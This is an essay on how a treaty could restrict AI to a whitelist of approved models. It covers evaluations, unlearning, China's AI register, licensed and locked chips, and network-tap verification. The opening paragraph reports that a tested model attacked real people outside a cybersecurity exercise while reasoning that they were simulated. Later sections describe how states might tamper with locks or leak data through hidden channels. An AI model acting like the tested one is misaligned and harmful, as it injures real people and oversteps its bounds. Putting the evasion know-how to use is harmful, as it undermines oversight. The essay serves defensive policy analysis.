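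Bad test results are easier to use than good ones. In July, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise, often reasoning that they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that its justifications for this belief were invalid. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks it is in a simulation. A treaty body could adopt the same principle and refuse to list a model that fails, without assuming that a model that passes is safe.

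### Models without the dangerous knowledge

Developers could also try to make a model incapable of the dangerous work. They could filter texts on the dangerous subject out of the training data, or use "unlearning", which alters a trained model's weights to remove knowledge. Training the model to refuse such work is a weaker alternative, since it leaves the ability in place. Scher thinks all of these methods may add value, but that making them robust is a significant challenge.

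Filtering can only help with models that nobody has trained yet, which would have to be fairly small under the MIRI draft. Inspectors would also have to verify what was in the training data. Scher points to proposed methods for proving that a developer trained a model on particular data, but these need more research before anyone could rely on them. Even a perfectly filtered model might get the missing knowledge from a document that a user pastes into the conversation.

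How much a developer has to remove depends on the danger. Recipes for nerve agents are a small and separable part of human writing, but the skills needed for AI research are mostly programming and mathematics. As an example, Scher suggests limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and capping the model's score on tests of AI research ability. Such a model would probably be much less useful for AI research, and also for the many customers who want help with programming.

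For existing models, the options are unlearning and refusal training. A model that has unlearned a subject gives the same wrong answers as one that never learned it, so testers again cannot rule out hidden ability. Refusals are even less reliable. Scher and colleagues note that users can fairly easily find inputs that make frontier models produce output their developers tried to prevent.

None of the four tests is good enough alone. Age and computation are the easiest to check but the weakest indicators of danger. Evaluations and filtering are aimed at the danger but are hard to trust. The parties would do best to admit models from before a fairly early date, unless they fail an evaluation, and to demand much more evidence for anything newer.

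### Who would decide

The parties could choose models by adapting the MIRI draft's procedure for approved training methods, in which a technical body keeps the list. The Executive Council appoints the body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them. The Council decides only by consensus. In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change certain rules, including the training limits, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

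If the parties ran a whitelist this way, the technical body would propose a model and either the United States or China could veto it. Disagreement would leave the model off the list, which fits Scher's cautious approach, but each government could block its rival's products for commercial reasons. Adding members to the Council would make admission harder. If each member independently vetoed 10% of applications, a Council of two would admit 81% and a Council of five would admit 59%. The members would probably bargain, accepting each other's models in return for approval of their own, and a model could then get onto the list for reasons unrelated to safety.

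Plan A, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, leaves more to bargaining. In one episode of the scenario, American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training technique, and the two presidents settle it by threatening and shouting at each other. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of the plan, argues that this leaves out the main purpose of an international agreement, since rules such as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure are supposed to produce different outcomes from those raw power would dictate. The critic also doubts that the two countries could agree on a tie-breaking rule, because any rule acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing.

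One of the planners replied that they had debated how much structure to impose. They would welcome a better proposal, but they consider even a loosely structured deal a significant improvement over no deal. That may be true of the deal as a whole, but a whitelist needs a more definite structure because every model must be either approved or rejected, and presidents can't debate each one.

The parties could agree on the tests in advance and admit any model that passes, unless a member raises a technical objection within a fixed time. A neutral panel could then rule on the objection. This would keep most decisions away from politicians, but only if both sides trusted the tests, and at present they would have good reason not to.

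### What a developer would have to disclose

The MIRI draft's rules for new training runs indicate how much a treaty body might want to see. Before any run that needs approval, the developer must hand over all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. The technical body can ask for the final model and versions saved during training, and can pause the run if it sees worrying abilities. It can also refuse permission if the developer doesn't provide enough access.

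In return, the developer gets some protection for its secrets. Staff of the technical body read the data under supervision, with a log of what they looked at, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building. The data could include medical records or classified material as well as trade secrets.

A whitelist application for a finished model would need the same records, as far as they still exist, plus a commitment to the weights. Testers would also need enough access to fine-tune the model, which an ordinary customer account does not always allow. This would be a big change from current practice, because much of today's testing takes place inside the companies that build the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes. According to Inc. Russia's account of the AISI letter, developers set their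 own level of acceptable risk, and outsiders often can't check whether they keep to it. AISI plans to publish draft standards within weeks, but they will be voluntary.

### China's register of AI services

China already runs a national approval list for AI, though for different purposes. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They require providers to register services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026). Providers must also put the service through an assessment. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a second filing, with the central regulator, for the algorithm behind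 the service.

China's register of generative AI services grew from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025) and 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The latest count is 1,245, after 133 additions in September and October (ABC Color, *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados*, 2026). The additions in those two months suggest that a determined state can process more than two applications a day. It is unclear whether it could keep up that pace while testing each model for the ability to do AI research.

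A treaty body could usefully spare a product a full examination when its only model is already on the whitelist. In China, companies that build an application on someone else's registered model go through a simpler local procedure, and 955 applications have done so. Each must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, according to *中国、611種類の生成AIサービスが届出を完了* (2025), published by 人民網, the online edition of the *People's Daily*.

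The regulator has begun to link the register to hardware. Since 29 September, the official network-access records for several iPhones have included the filing numbers of the AI models on board, according to 經濟通's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026). Older iPhones that do not support Apple's AI features have no such numbers. The link exists only on paper and would not stop a phone's chip from running a different model.

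The register is far from a treaty whitelist. The registration number for Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, better known abroad as Qwen, ends in 20230901, apparently a date in September 2023. Alibaba has released several generations of the model since then. If the number still covers the current version, the entry identifies a product but not which weights are running. The register covers services that can sway the public, so a company could apparently keep a powerful model for its own researchers without registering it, whereas Cankaya's rules would cover internal use.

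Registration doesn't keep all unregistered products off the market either. In the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a July newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所. That is over eleven times the number of services now on the register.

### Power over speech, competition and other states

The Chinese rules also require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid prohibited content. A government can therefore use the same approval procedure to check for safety and to control what people read. Scher warns that verification measures without adequate safeguards could be misused for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and a whitelist is clearly open to such misuse.

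Control over the list would also be worth a lot of money. Companies with models on it would face less competition, and if the parties admitted only models from before a cut-off date, no newcomer could enter the market with its own model. Testing and disclosure would cost a small developer proportionately more than a large one. Developers in France or India would need approval from the US and Chinese governments. Under the MIRI draft, their own governments could join the Council's debates if invited, but would have no veto unless they became members.

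In response to the general charge of authoritarianism, Scher and colleagues argue that if the race continues, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They think safeguards such as shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency could reduce the risk of abuse under a treaty. Their argument depends on their forecast. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near will think the treaty gives up some freedom for certain to prevent a loss that is only speculative.

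Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A by comparing it to drug regulation. The United States requires factories and pharmacies that handle drugs such as Xanax to register and submit to inspections, which annoys doctors and patients but has not turned the country into a dystopia. The blogger guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. He accepts that the plan's ban on new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom.

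The comparison with Xanax works well for chips but less well for a list of models, because people ask AI models about politics and history. Plan A tries to limit this danger by making companies publish their research, so that more of them can keep up. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. The blogger is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban on open-weight models without the duty to publish.

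A commenter on the critical essay about Plan A goes further. The commenter argues that any plan to control AI while spreading power has a similar version that keeps the controls but leaves the power with whoever runs them, and that the governments in charge would always prefer that version. "Always" is too strong, since governments do sometimes accept limits on their power, but the commenter is right that the planners have no mechanism to enforce the version that spreads power. The planner replied to the essay that rival plans are open to the same abuse, and that Plan A at least gives the public more information and puts frontier AI in more hands.

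If China and the United States could each veto additions to the list, neither could add a dangerous model on its own, but either could still keep out a model because it disliked what the model told people. The treaty could make that harder by limiting the grounds for refusal to a few specific dangers, such as the ability to do banned research, and by requiring any member that refuses a model to publish its evidence. A government could still invent a pretext, but other countries and the developer could challenge it.

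## Chips that run only licensed models

Once the parties have agreed on a list, they can either check afterwards what the chips ran or build the list into the chips. Locking the chips is stricter, because an inspector who reads records may discover an unlisted model only after people have used it, whereas a locked chip would not have run it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the closest thing to a whitelist enforced in hardware. An international authority would certify particular jobs, such as "Inference on the Llama 70B model on a DGX H100 server", and issue the code for them. (Llama is a family of open-weight models from Meta, and a DGX H100 is an Nvidia server with eight chips.) AI chips would then run only approved code. The paper covers this proposal briefly, as one of many mechanisms, and nobody has built it,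 but engineers have designed simpler locks in more detail.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, distinguishes authorisation, which means approving work before a chip runs it, from hardware-level controls, which limit what a chip can do at all. A licence is a form of authorisation, whereas making a chip physically bad at training is a hardware-level control, and such a chip would run unlisted models as readily as listed ones.

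### One request, step by step

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out the steps for a lock that switches a whole chip on or off. With a check on the weights added, a chip serving a listed chatbot would go through the following sequence:

1. **Start-up.** The chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. It also compares the firmware's version number with a minimum stored in protected memory, so that the owner can't load an old version without the lock.
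2. **Licence.** The firmware looks for a licence with valid signatures, this chip's number and a licence number higher than any it has already used. It records the new number so that the owner can't use the licence twice.
3. **Loading.** The operator sends the weights and the serving program to the chip, which hashes both and compares the results with the licence. It then blocks further writing to that part of its memory.
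4. **Running.** A user's question arrives, and the program runs it through the weights and returns an answer. A meter subtracts the work from the licence's allowance.
5. **Logging.** The chip adds the licence number, the model's hash and the amount of work to a signed record, which need not include the user's words.
6. **Refusing.** If a hash doesn't match or the allowance runs out, the chip reports an error and does no more work until it has a valid licence and a matching model.

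Users would barely notice the checks, because the slow ones happen when the chip starts or loads a model, and chips that share a large model can each hash their own part at the same time.

After loading a model, the chip can block writes to the memory that holds the weights, which stops the operator from swapping the model once it has passed the check. But the chip still needs some writable memory for the conversation it is processing, and the approved program must never treat data in that memory as new weights.

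### Licences that run out

Petrie's scheme is called offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection. The owner can deliver a licence by any route, since the signature shows whether it is genuine. If a regulator stops issuing licences, the chips soon stop working, even stolen or smuggled ones.

His licence contains a chip number, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) and the regulator's signature. His example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles per second would use up in 5.8 days. He estimated that developers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 already has the necessary start-up checks, but it is unclear how much protected memory the chip has left for recording used licences.

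Petrie's design is simple partly because the licence doesn't name a model. He expected it to be easier to build than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia added to some graphics cards in 2021, because those cards had to detect what kind of work they were doing. A chip with a whitelist would also have to identify what it was running, though comparing a hash is easier than detecting mining.

The parties could keep Petrie's simple lock and enforce the list through licence renewals. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that a regulator could withhold the next licence until auditors have evidence that the chips followed the rules under the last one. An owner could then run an unlisted model for a few days or weeks before losing the use of the chips. This would work with much simpler chips, but only if auditors had another way to find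 out which models had run.

Short licences limit the damage from cheating, but the chip has to keep a record of each licence it has used. Petrie suggests recording them in fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burned one fuse, a chip with 100 fuses would need licences of at least 18 days to last five years. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a request containing a random number and accept only a reply that included the same number. The chip would then need no record of old licences, but the regulator would have to answer every time a chip started up.

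Another weakness of counting cycles is that a licence doesn't run out while the chip is idle. An owner who expected a dispute could stockpile licences and keep using the chips after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie would make owners prove that they had used their old licences before they received more. An expiry date would solve the problem more directly, but the chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back.

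### What a licence would contain

A licence for a treaty whitelist might look like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Licence number | 4817 | Prevents the owner from using the licence twice |
| Chip numbers | The 72 chips in one rack | Prevents the owner from copying the licence to other chips |
| Model | Root hash of the listed weights | Limits the chips to one listed model |
| Serving program | Hash of the approved program | Keeps out programs that could swap or alter the weights |
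| Work allowed | Inference only, 5.2 × 10¹⁵ cycles per chip | Caps use at 30 days of continuous running at 2 billion cycles per second |
| Dates | 1 to 30 January 2027 | Prevents stockpiling |
| Minimum firmware version | 12 | Makes the owner install security repairs |
| Signatures | Any three of five named authorities | Prevents forgery and approval by one government alone |

The licence number, chip number, cycles and signature come from Petrie, who also suggests requiring several regulators to sign. Petrie and Aarne add the minimum version. The two hashes would turn the licence into a whitelist entry. The words "inference only" would not restrict the chip by themselves, so the approved program would have to contain no training functions.

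The signatures are the hardest field to agree on. If a licence needed only one signature, from either the United States or China, each government could license its own forbidden models. If it needed both, either government could shut down the other's data centres by declining to sign. Adding three other authorities and requiring any three of the five signatures would prevent both, but a superpower would then depend on other countries' signatures to keep its AI running. In their study of verification, Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that enforce rules as well as check them, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

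Petrie and Aarne discuss a minimum level of service that nobody could revoke, under which the chips would keep running at reduced speed. A whitelist could provide this by permanently licensing a few older models. A government would then have less to fear from a dispute, but if someone found a security flaw in the permanent version, repairing it would require the chip owner's cooperation.

### Weights that only certain chips can read

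Encryption can tie a model to particular chips. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key, then encrypts that key separately for each approved chip. Each chip uses its own secret to recover the key and decrypts the weights internally, so a copy of the encrypted file is useless on an unapproved chip. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of programmable chip locks, includes this among the rules that such hardware could enforce. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes something similar for office and home computers, so that customers can't move a licensed model from one machine to another.

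Encryption can restrict a model to approved chips, but the owner of an approved chip could still load an ordinary, unencrypted model. To enforce a whitelist, the chip would also have to reject any weights that the treaty body had not signed.

Encryption also does nothing about copies that already exist. Developers train large models on many machines and save many versions along the way, and the best open-weight models take up only about 1 TB. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, nobody has worked out how to prove that a developer has deleted a model's weights. A state could therefore encrypt its official copy of a dangerous model and keep an unencrypted one to run on hidden chips.

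Encryption is more useful for reassuring developers, who might otherwise refuse to let treaty equipment handle their weights. Some of the technology exists. The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware Backed Compute Governance* describes a proof of concept, built with Mithril Security, for leasing a confidential model to a customer the developer doesn't trust. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and the other chips in its server would take about 3% of the H100's computing power, while encrypting all traffic between the H100 and its memory would take about 11%. Putting the chip and its memory inside one protective casing would make the memory encryption unnecessary.

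### A guard processor beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put the checks on a separate small computer. Petrie and Aarne's design combines a "guarantee processor", which watches the AI chip and applies the rules, with a secure enclosure that protects both the processor and the chip from tampering. Authorised parties could change the rules by signing an update.

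In the strongest version, all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way to the AI chip. The processor could hash weights as they arrive and block any that are not on the whitelist. It could also redo a small random sample of the chip's arithmetic to confirm that the chip is doing the declared work. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip so that it can do this checking.

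A whitelist is one of the easier rules for such a system to enforce. Much of Petrie and Aarne's report concerns harder tasks, such as adding up the FLOP in a training run across many chips. They also describe limiting developers to a restricted set of commands on the hardware, which suits a whitelist well. The only commands could be to load a listed model, send it a request and return an answer. The drawback is that engineers could no longer write their own code to make a model run faster.

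A separate processor is easier for a rival to trust than a whole AI chip, because it is simpler and its designers can publish the plans without revealing the AI chip's secrets. Engineers might also be able to add it to existing machines. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which already handles data passing between servers. The new card could read the AI chip's memory too, but a sophisticated owner might be able to feed it false readings.

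They estimate that a project costing $10 million to $100 million could develop a working system, which could be deployed in two to four years if it proved easy to fit to current machines. They think operators would tolerate an extra cost of roughly 1% to 2% ordinarily and roughly 5% if regulations required it.

### Sealed inference modules

The parties could seal a listed model in a box with the chips that run it, instead of monitoring general-purpose chips. The box's only opening would accept prompts and return answers. The treaty body would check the weights before closing the box, and inspectors would check the seal afterwards.

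Security specialists already want similar hardware to prevent the theft of model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects by importance. Protecting models while they run, using the sealed areas that some chips already have, came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. A module built to stop thieves from taking weights could also stop its owner from loading different ones, but the designers would have to plan for an owner who wants to break it.

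Repairing a sealed rack would be awkward. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, and that hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips could have as many as 11 hardware interruptions a year, although a restart would fix some of them. Each repair that involved opening the rack would give the owner a chance to tamper with it, so the builders could include spare chips. They would also have to remove the heat. Each Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts, so 72 of them could produce 86 kilowatts, and every coolant pipe through the rack's wall is a possible way in.

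### Chips that are bad at training

Some companies, including Amazon and Groq, make chips specifically for inference. If these chips couldn't train models, the parties might exempt them from checks on training. Scher and Thiergart warn that owners could probably adapt some of them for training without much effort, and cite a blog post about training on Amazon's Inferentia chips. Other designs may already be unsuitable for training because they perform operations in a rigid order, but a determined state would work hard to get around that. Scher and Thiergart estimate that properly restricted chips would take one to four years to develop.

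Training and inference use the same arithmetic. A simple layer of a model multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W* to get *Wx*. Training also calculates how the error depends on the layer, which takes two more multiplications, *Wᵀg* and *gxᵀ*, where *g* measures the error at the layer's output and ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped. It then changes the weights to *W* − *ηgxᵀ*, where the small number *η* sets the step size. A designer therefore can't block training by removing the multiplication circuits, because inference needs them too.

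A stricter design would instead restrict the last step, which is changing the weights. Only a guarded loading circuit could write to the memory that holds the weights, and it would accept only listed files. The designer could also leave out the memory that training needs for intermediate results, fix the order of operations, and make the connections between chips too slow for large training runs. Each restriction would make the chip less adaptable to new kinds of model. Someone could still train a model by using the chip to calculate *gxᵀ* and sending the result to unrestricted chips elsewhere, but training would be slower.

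A chip that was useless for training could still run a forbidden model trained elsewhere, so its loading circuit would also need the whitelist.

### One model fixed in silicon

The Canadian company Taalas has gone further by building a model into the chip itself. Ordinary chips repeatedly fetch weights from memory, but Taalas turns the weights and the flow of data between them into transistors, as SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) explains. Its demonstration chip, the HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Taalas reports that the chip produces more than 17,000 tokens per second for each user. According to a February 2026 article by CNX Software, that is about ten times the speed of a chip from Cerebras, another maker of fast inference hardware, and the HC1 uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build.

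This is appealing for a treaty because the owner can't load an unlisted model or update the main weights. Inspectors wouldn't need to check hashes while the chip was running, and the chip wouldn't need a licence to identify its model. Inspectors could instead compare the factory's design with the list entry, then scan a random sample of finished chips to check that they match the design. Baker and colleagues say that reliably comparing a scanned chip with its design still needs research.

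CNX Software reports that the HC1 accepts adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, and that users can adjust how much text it handles at once. The adapters sit in ordinary memory, so an inspector would have to check them. A cheat could also use the chip for reinforcement learning by computing updates elsewhere and swapping in new adapters. A treaty version of the chip would need to leave out adapters or accept only listed ones.

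The chip also contains a modified version of Meta's weights. *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026) reports that Taalas rounded the original weights to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, which the company describes as "aggressively quantized". The parties would have to test this version and list it separately.

A model fixed in silicon cannot be updated, so if testers discovered that a listed model was dangerous, inspectors would have to disconnect or collect every chip that contained it. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) says that Taalas can get from a model to a chip design in two months, but replacing chips in data centres around the world would take longer. Chips of this kind would therefore suit old, well-understood models that the parties expected to keep for years.

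Size is another limit. The HC1 is 815 square millimetres, about as large as AI chips get, so at the same density a model with a trillion weights would need 125 of them. The technology may improve now that a large company wants it. On 6 August, AMD (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulators' approval, and that it plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own general-purpose AI chips. Inspectors would still have to check any programmable chip that shares a server with a fixed one.

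### Tampering by a state

A chip's lock has to withstand tampering by an owner with physical access to it, and under a treaty that owner may be a government. Petrie says that his firmware lock is vulnerable to physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat even the best enclosures available today, although nobody knows how much it would cost per chip. O'Gara, Kulp and other researchers reached a similar conclusion after a workshop in August 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists resistance to state-level tampering as an open problem, along with privacy, cost and the time needed to produce the hardware.

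Chips that show marks of tampering may be enough against a cheat who wants to stay hidden. The think tank CNAS (2024) recommends such "tamper-evident" chips as a feasible next step, followed by fully tamper-proof ones. Suppose a state alters 1% of its chips and inspectors examine 300 at random. If an examination always reveals tampering, the chance that they miss every altered chip is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Altering even 1,000 chips in a data centre of 100,000 would therefore be risky for the state.

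Marks are useless against a government that has decided to leave the treaty openly. It could expel the inspectors and put thousands of experts to work on the locks. To stop the experts from succeeding, the chips would have to disable themselves when opened. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to do this, such as a stored electric charge that burns out critical circuits. A false alarm would then destroy an expensive chip, and a government might reasonably worry that its rival had found a way to set off the alarm.

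*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which stops essential operations unless it has permission. An attacker would have to defeat every block without damaging the chip around it. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. The blocks would make a licence harder to evade, but they would check only for permission to run, so other circuits would still have to check the model.

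### Manufacturers the other side doesn't trust

China would have good reason to distrust a lock designed by Nvidia, as would the United States with one designed by Huawei. A manufacturer could hide a way for its own government to get around the lock, or a way to switch off or sabotage the other side's chips. Whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key could replace the firmware that enforces the licence, even if the treaty body's keys were safe.

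Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and scanning randomly chosen chips to compare them with it. They also suggest putting three processors from different manufacturers in each machine and acting on the majority's answer. If the United States, China and a third country supplied one each, no single supplier could unlock the machine. This seems much more realistic for a small guarantee processor than for the AI chip, whose design is both a trade secret and far more complicated. A state that took part in the design could still introduce a weakness too subtle for the others to notice, for example in how the enclosure responds to a laser.

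### The comparison with digital rights management

Film and game companies have long tried to let customers play a work without being able to copy it. Their methods, known as digital rights management (DRM), have a poor record. Programmers broke the encryption on DVDs in 1999, a few years after the format appeared. Nvidia's limits on cryptocurrency mining also failed on one of its cards in 2021, when the company accidentally released software that removed them.

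The comparison with film copy protection holds best for encrypted weights. A film pirate has to defeat only one player, because everyone can then share the copy. Petrie and Aarne point out that stealing a model might likewise require breaking only one device, whereas evading licences could mean altering thousands or millions of chips. If a lock cost $10,000 per chip to defeat, it would give little protection to a valuable secret model, but unlocking 100,000 chips would cost $1 billion and involve many people who might reveal it.

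That advantage disappears if the flaw is in the software or if someone steals a signing key, because the same attack then works on every chip. A treaty body could respond by requiring newer firmware in the next licence, which DVD makers could not do for players already in people's homes. It could also send inspectors. But a state has far more money and expertise than film pirates, who were mostly hobbyists.

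Some consumer locks have done better. CNAS (2024) calls the security module in iPhones and MacBooks highly reliable and notes that many video games use a security chip to prevent cheating. The iPhone offers only limited encouragement because its owner usually wants the lock to work. Games are a closer match because the potential cheater owns the computer, but a player has much less at stake than a government trying to run a forbidden model.

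### Chips already installed

When a treaty took effect, millions of existing chips would have no such lock. A firmware update could add one to some of them quickly, but the manufacturer would have to write and sign the update, and the owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. That might persuade a company that depends on Nvidia, but not a government with its own chip industry. Baker and colleagues warn that chips without adequate security may have to be replaced.

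Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would take one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Replacing the older chips would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total, finishing between 2030 and 2034 if manufacturers started now.

A treaty could further slow the shift to locked chips. The estimate assumes that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grows about 2.3-fold each year. At that rate, the chips in use today would provide only 8% of the total after three years, even if nobody retired any. If a treaty held growth to 20% a year, they would still provide 58%. A whitelist would also have to cover old chips for longer than a training limit would, because chips too old for frontier training can still serve models. Unless governments were willing to scrap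 most of their AI hardware, they would need some way to check chips without locks for years before locks could enforce the whitelist.

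## Checking which model ordinary chips have served

The natural place to check chips without locks is their cables, because a chip's output is of little use to its owner until it leaves the data centre.

An AI data centre has two main networks. The frontend network carries prompts, answers and files between the racks and the outside world. The backend network connects chips working on the same job and carries far more data. Cankaya's verification system puts network taps on the frontend. Tapping the frontend is cheaper, and the text there reveals more about what a model is doing than the tables of numbers on the backend. Backend taps are also further from being ready. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a study of the overhead of cryptographic proofs, found no published design that hashes the tables of numbers as they travel between chips.

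### One answer, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain a tax form. The request enters a "pod" of a few hundred chips whose only connection to the outside is a tapped cable. The chips run the model and send the answer back along the same cable.

The tap groups the passing data and hashes each group. It is deliberately simple, with fixed circuits and no software, and it can't detect where one answer ends and the next begins. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, argues that people could physically inspect a device this simple, while a separate facility does the complicated checks. The tap sends out only hashes. It doesn't add timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message, so each party records for itself when a hash arrives.

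The hashes leave on an optical fibre. A splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, gives the prover an identical copy. The prover calculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic and compares the two sets to confirm that the verifier's tap is sending nothing else. The prover's equipment then retransmits the hashes on its own schedule, to remove any signal hidden in their timing or in the light itself, and a second splitter lets the verifier check that they arrived unaltered. Both sides have to trust the glass, which they can examine under a microscope, but not each other's chips.

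The hashes commit the prover to the traffic that passed along the cable. The prover keeps that traffic and writes a manifest recording what each run of hashes covers, such as an answer from a particular listed model.

Later, the verifier picks a hash at random and sends its choice down a one-way link into a sealed room in the data centre. The prover supplies the recorded traffic, the manifest entry and the details of how the chips did the work. The room holds at least three computers: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each computer checks the traffic against the hash, reassembles the question and the answer, and confirms that the weights and serving program are a listed pair. It then runs the question through those weights and compares the result with the recorded answer.

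This last step needs a fast AI chip, which nobody fully trusts. Each party's small, secure computer therefore gives the fast chip the question but withholds the recorded answer. A sabotaged chip then can't copy the answer, so it can pass only by running the model correctly.

If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room and goes to both sides. For honest work, the verdict might contain only the hash the verifier asked about. If the prover can't produce data matching the hash, it fails the check outright. If the replay gives a different answer, either the prover described the work falsely or something broke, and the parties investigate. If the computers disagree, nothing leaves the room and the parties also investigate.

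A successful replay shows that a listed model accounts for the answer, but not what else the chips did. A rack could also run an unlisted model and send the results out through another channel, so the verifier has to block any other channels as well.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that does this for the tapped cable. Network packets have header fields that the sender can fill with almost any value, and a cheat could use them to carry data. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers that neither party controls. The prover and the verifier each commit to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If one party supplies 0110 and the other 1100, the result is 1010. The result is random as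 long as at least one party chose at random. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.

Data could also leave by radio, sound or the power supply. Cankaya thinks that enclosures, filters and jamming could hold these channels below kilobits per second, but that blocking them completely would be much harder.

### How many answers to check

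The verifier can't replay everything. Let *p* be the chance that it replays any given piece of work. If the operator slips in *k* false pieces, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose the sealed room has 1% of the data centre's computing power, and replaying a piece of work takes ten times as much computing as the original run because the room has to imitate a different chip's arithmetic. The room can then replay 0.1% of the work, so *p* = 0.001. If an operator runs 1,000 false pieces, the verifier will sample one of them on average, and the chance of detection is 63%. After 3,000 false pieces, the chance is 95%.

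The parties would have to limit the size of a piece. A thousand false pieces would do little harm if each were a short answer, but a great deal if one could be a month of computing on a whole rack.

Replaying 0.1% of all work would mean 17 million replays a day in Cankaya's reference data centre, where 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests daily. He relies on much smaller samples. If a share *f* of the work is false and the verifier makes *n* random checks, its chance of catching at least one false piece is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 3,000 random checks find nothing false, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the work was false, however large the data centre is.

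That result is weaker than it sounds, since 0.1% of 17 billion answers is 17 million a day. But with 3,000 new checks every day, an operator who falsified 0.1% of the answers would have less than one chance in a billion of going undetected for a week. To have an even chance of going undetected for a year, the operator could falsify only about 11,000 answers a day.

Eleven thousand answers would be useless to a commercial chatbot business, but they might be valuable to a small team using a forbidden model for research. A whitelist therefore needs more checks than a ban on large training runs, because a cheat would have to misuse a lot of hardware to break the ban.

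### Why the same question can get different answers

These calculations assume that honest work always passes, but it may fail because rounding differences can change a model's choice of word. The order in which a chip adds numbers affects the rounding, and it depends partly on how many requests the chip handles together. The same weights might therefore give a user different answers at busy and quiet times. Chatbots also choose words partly at random, but the operator can record the starting number, or seed, of the random sequence so that the verifier can repeat it.

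One remedy is deterministic serving, which uses programs that add numbers in the same order whatever else the chip is doing. Developers who have tried it report modest slowdowns. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published such programs for its V4 model, and Cankaya and colleagues describe the reported slowdown as "supposedly minimal". The American company Thinking Machines has put the slowdown at 5%, which in a data centre with 200,000 chips would be like losing 10,000 of them.

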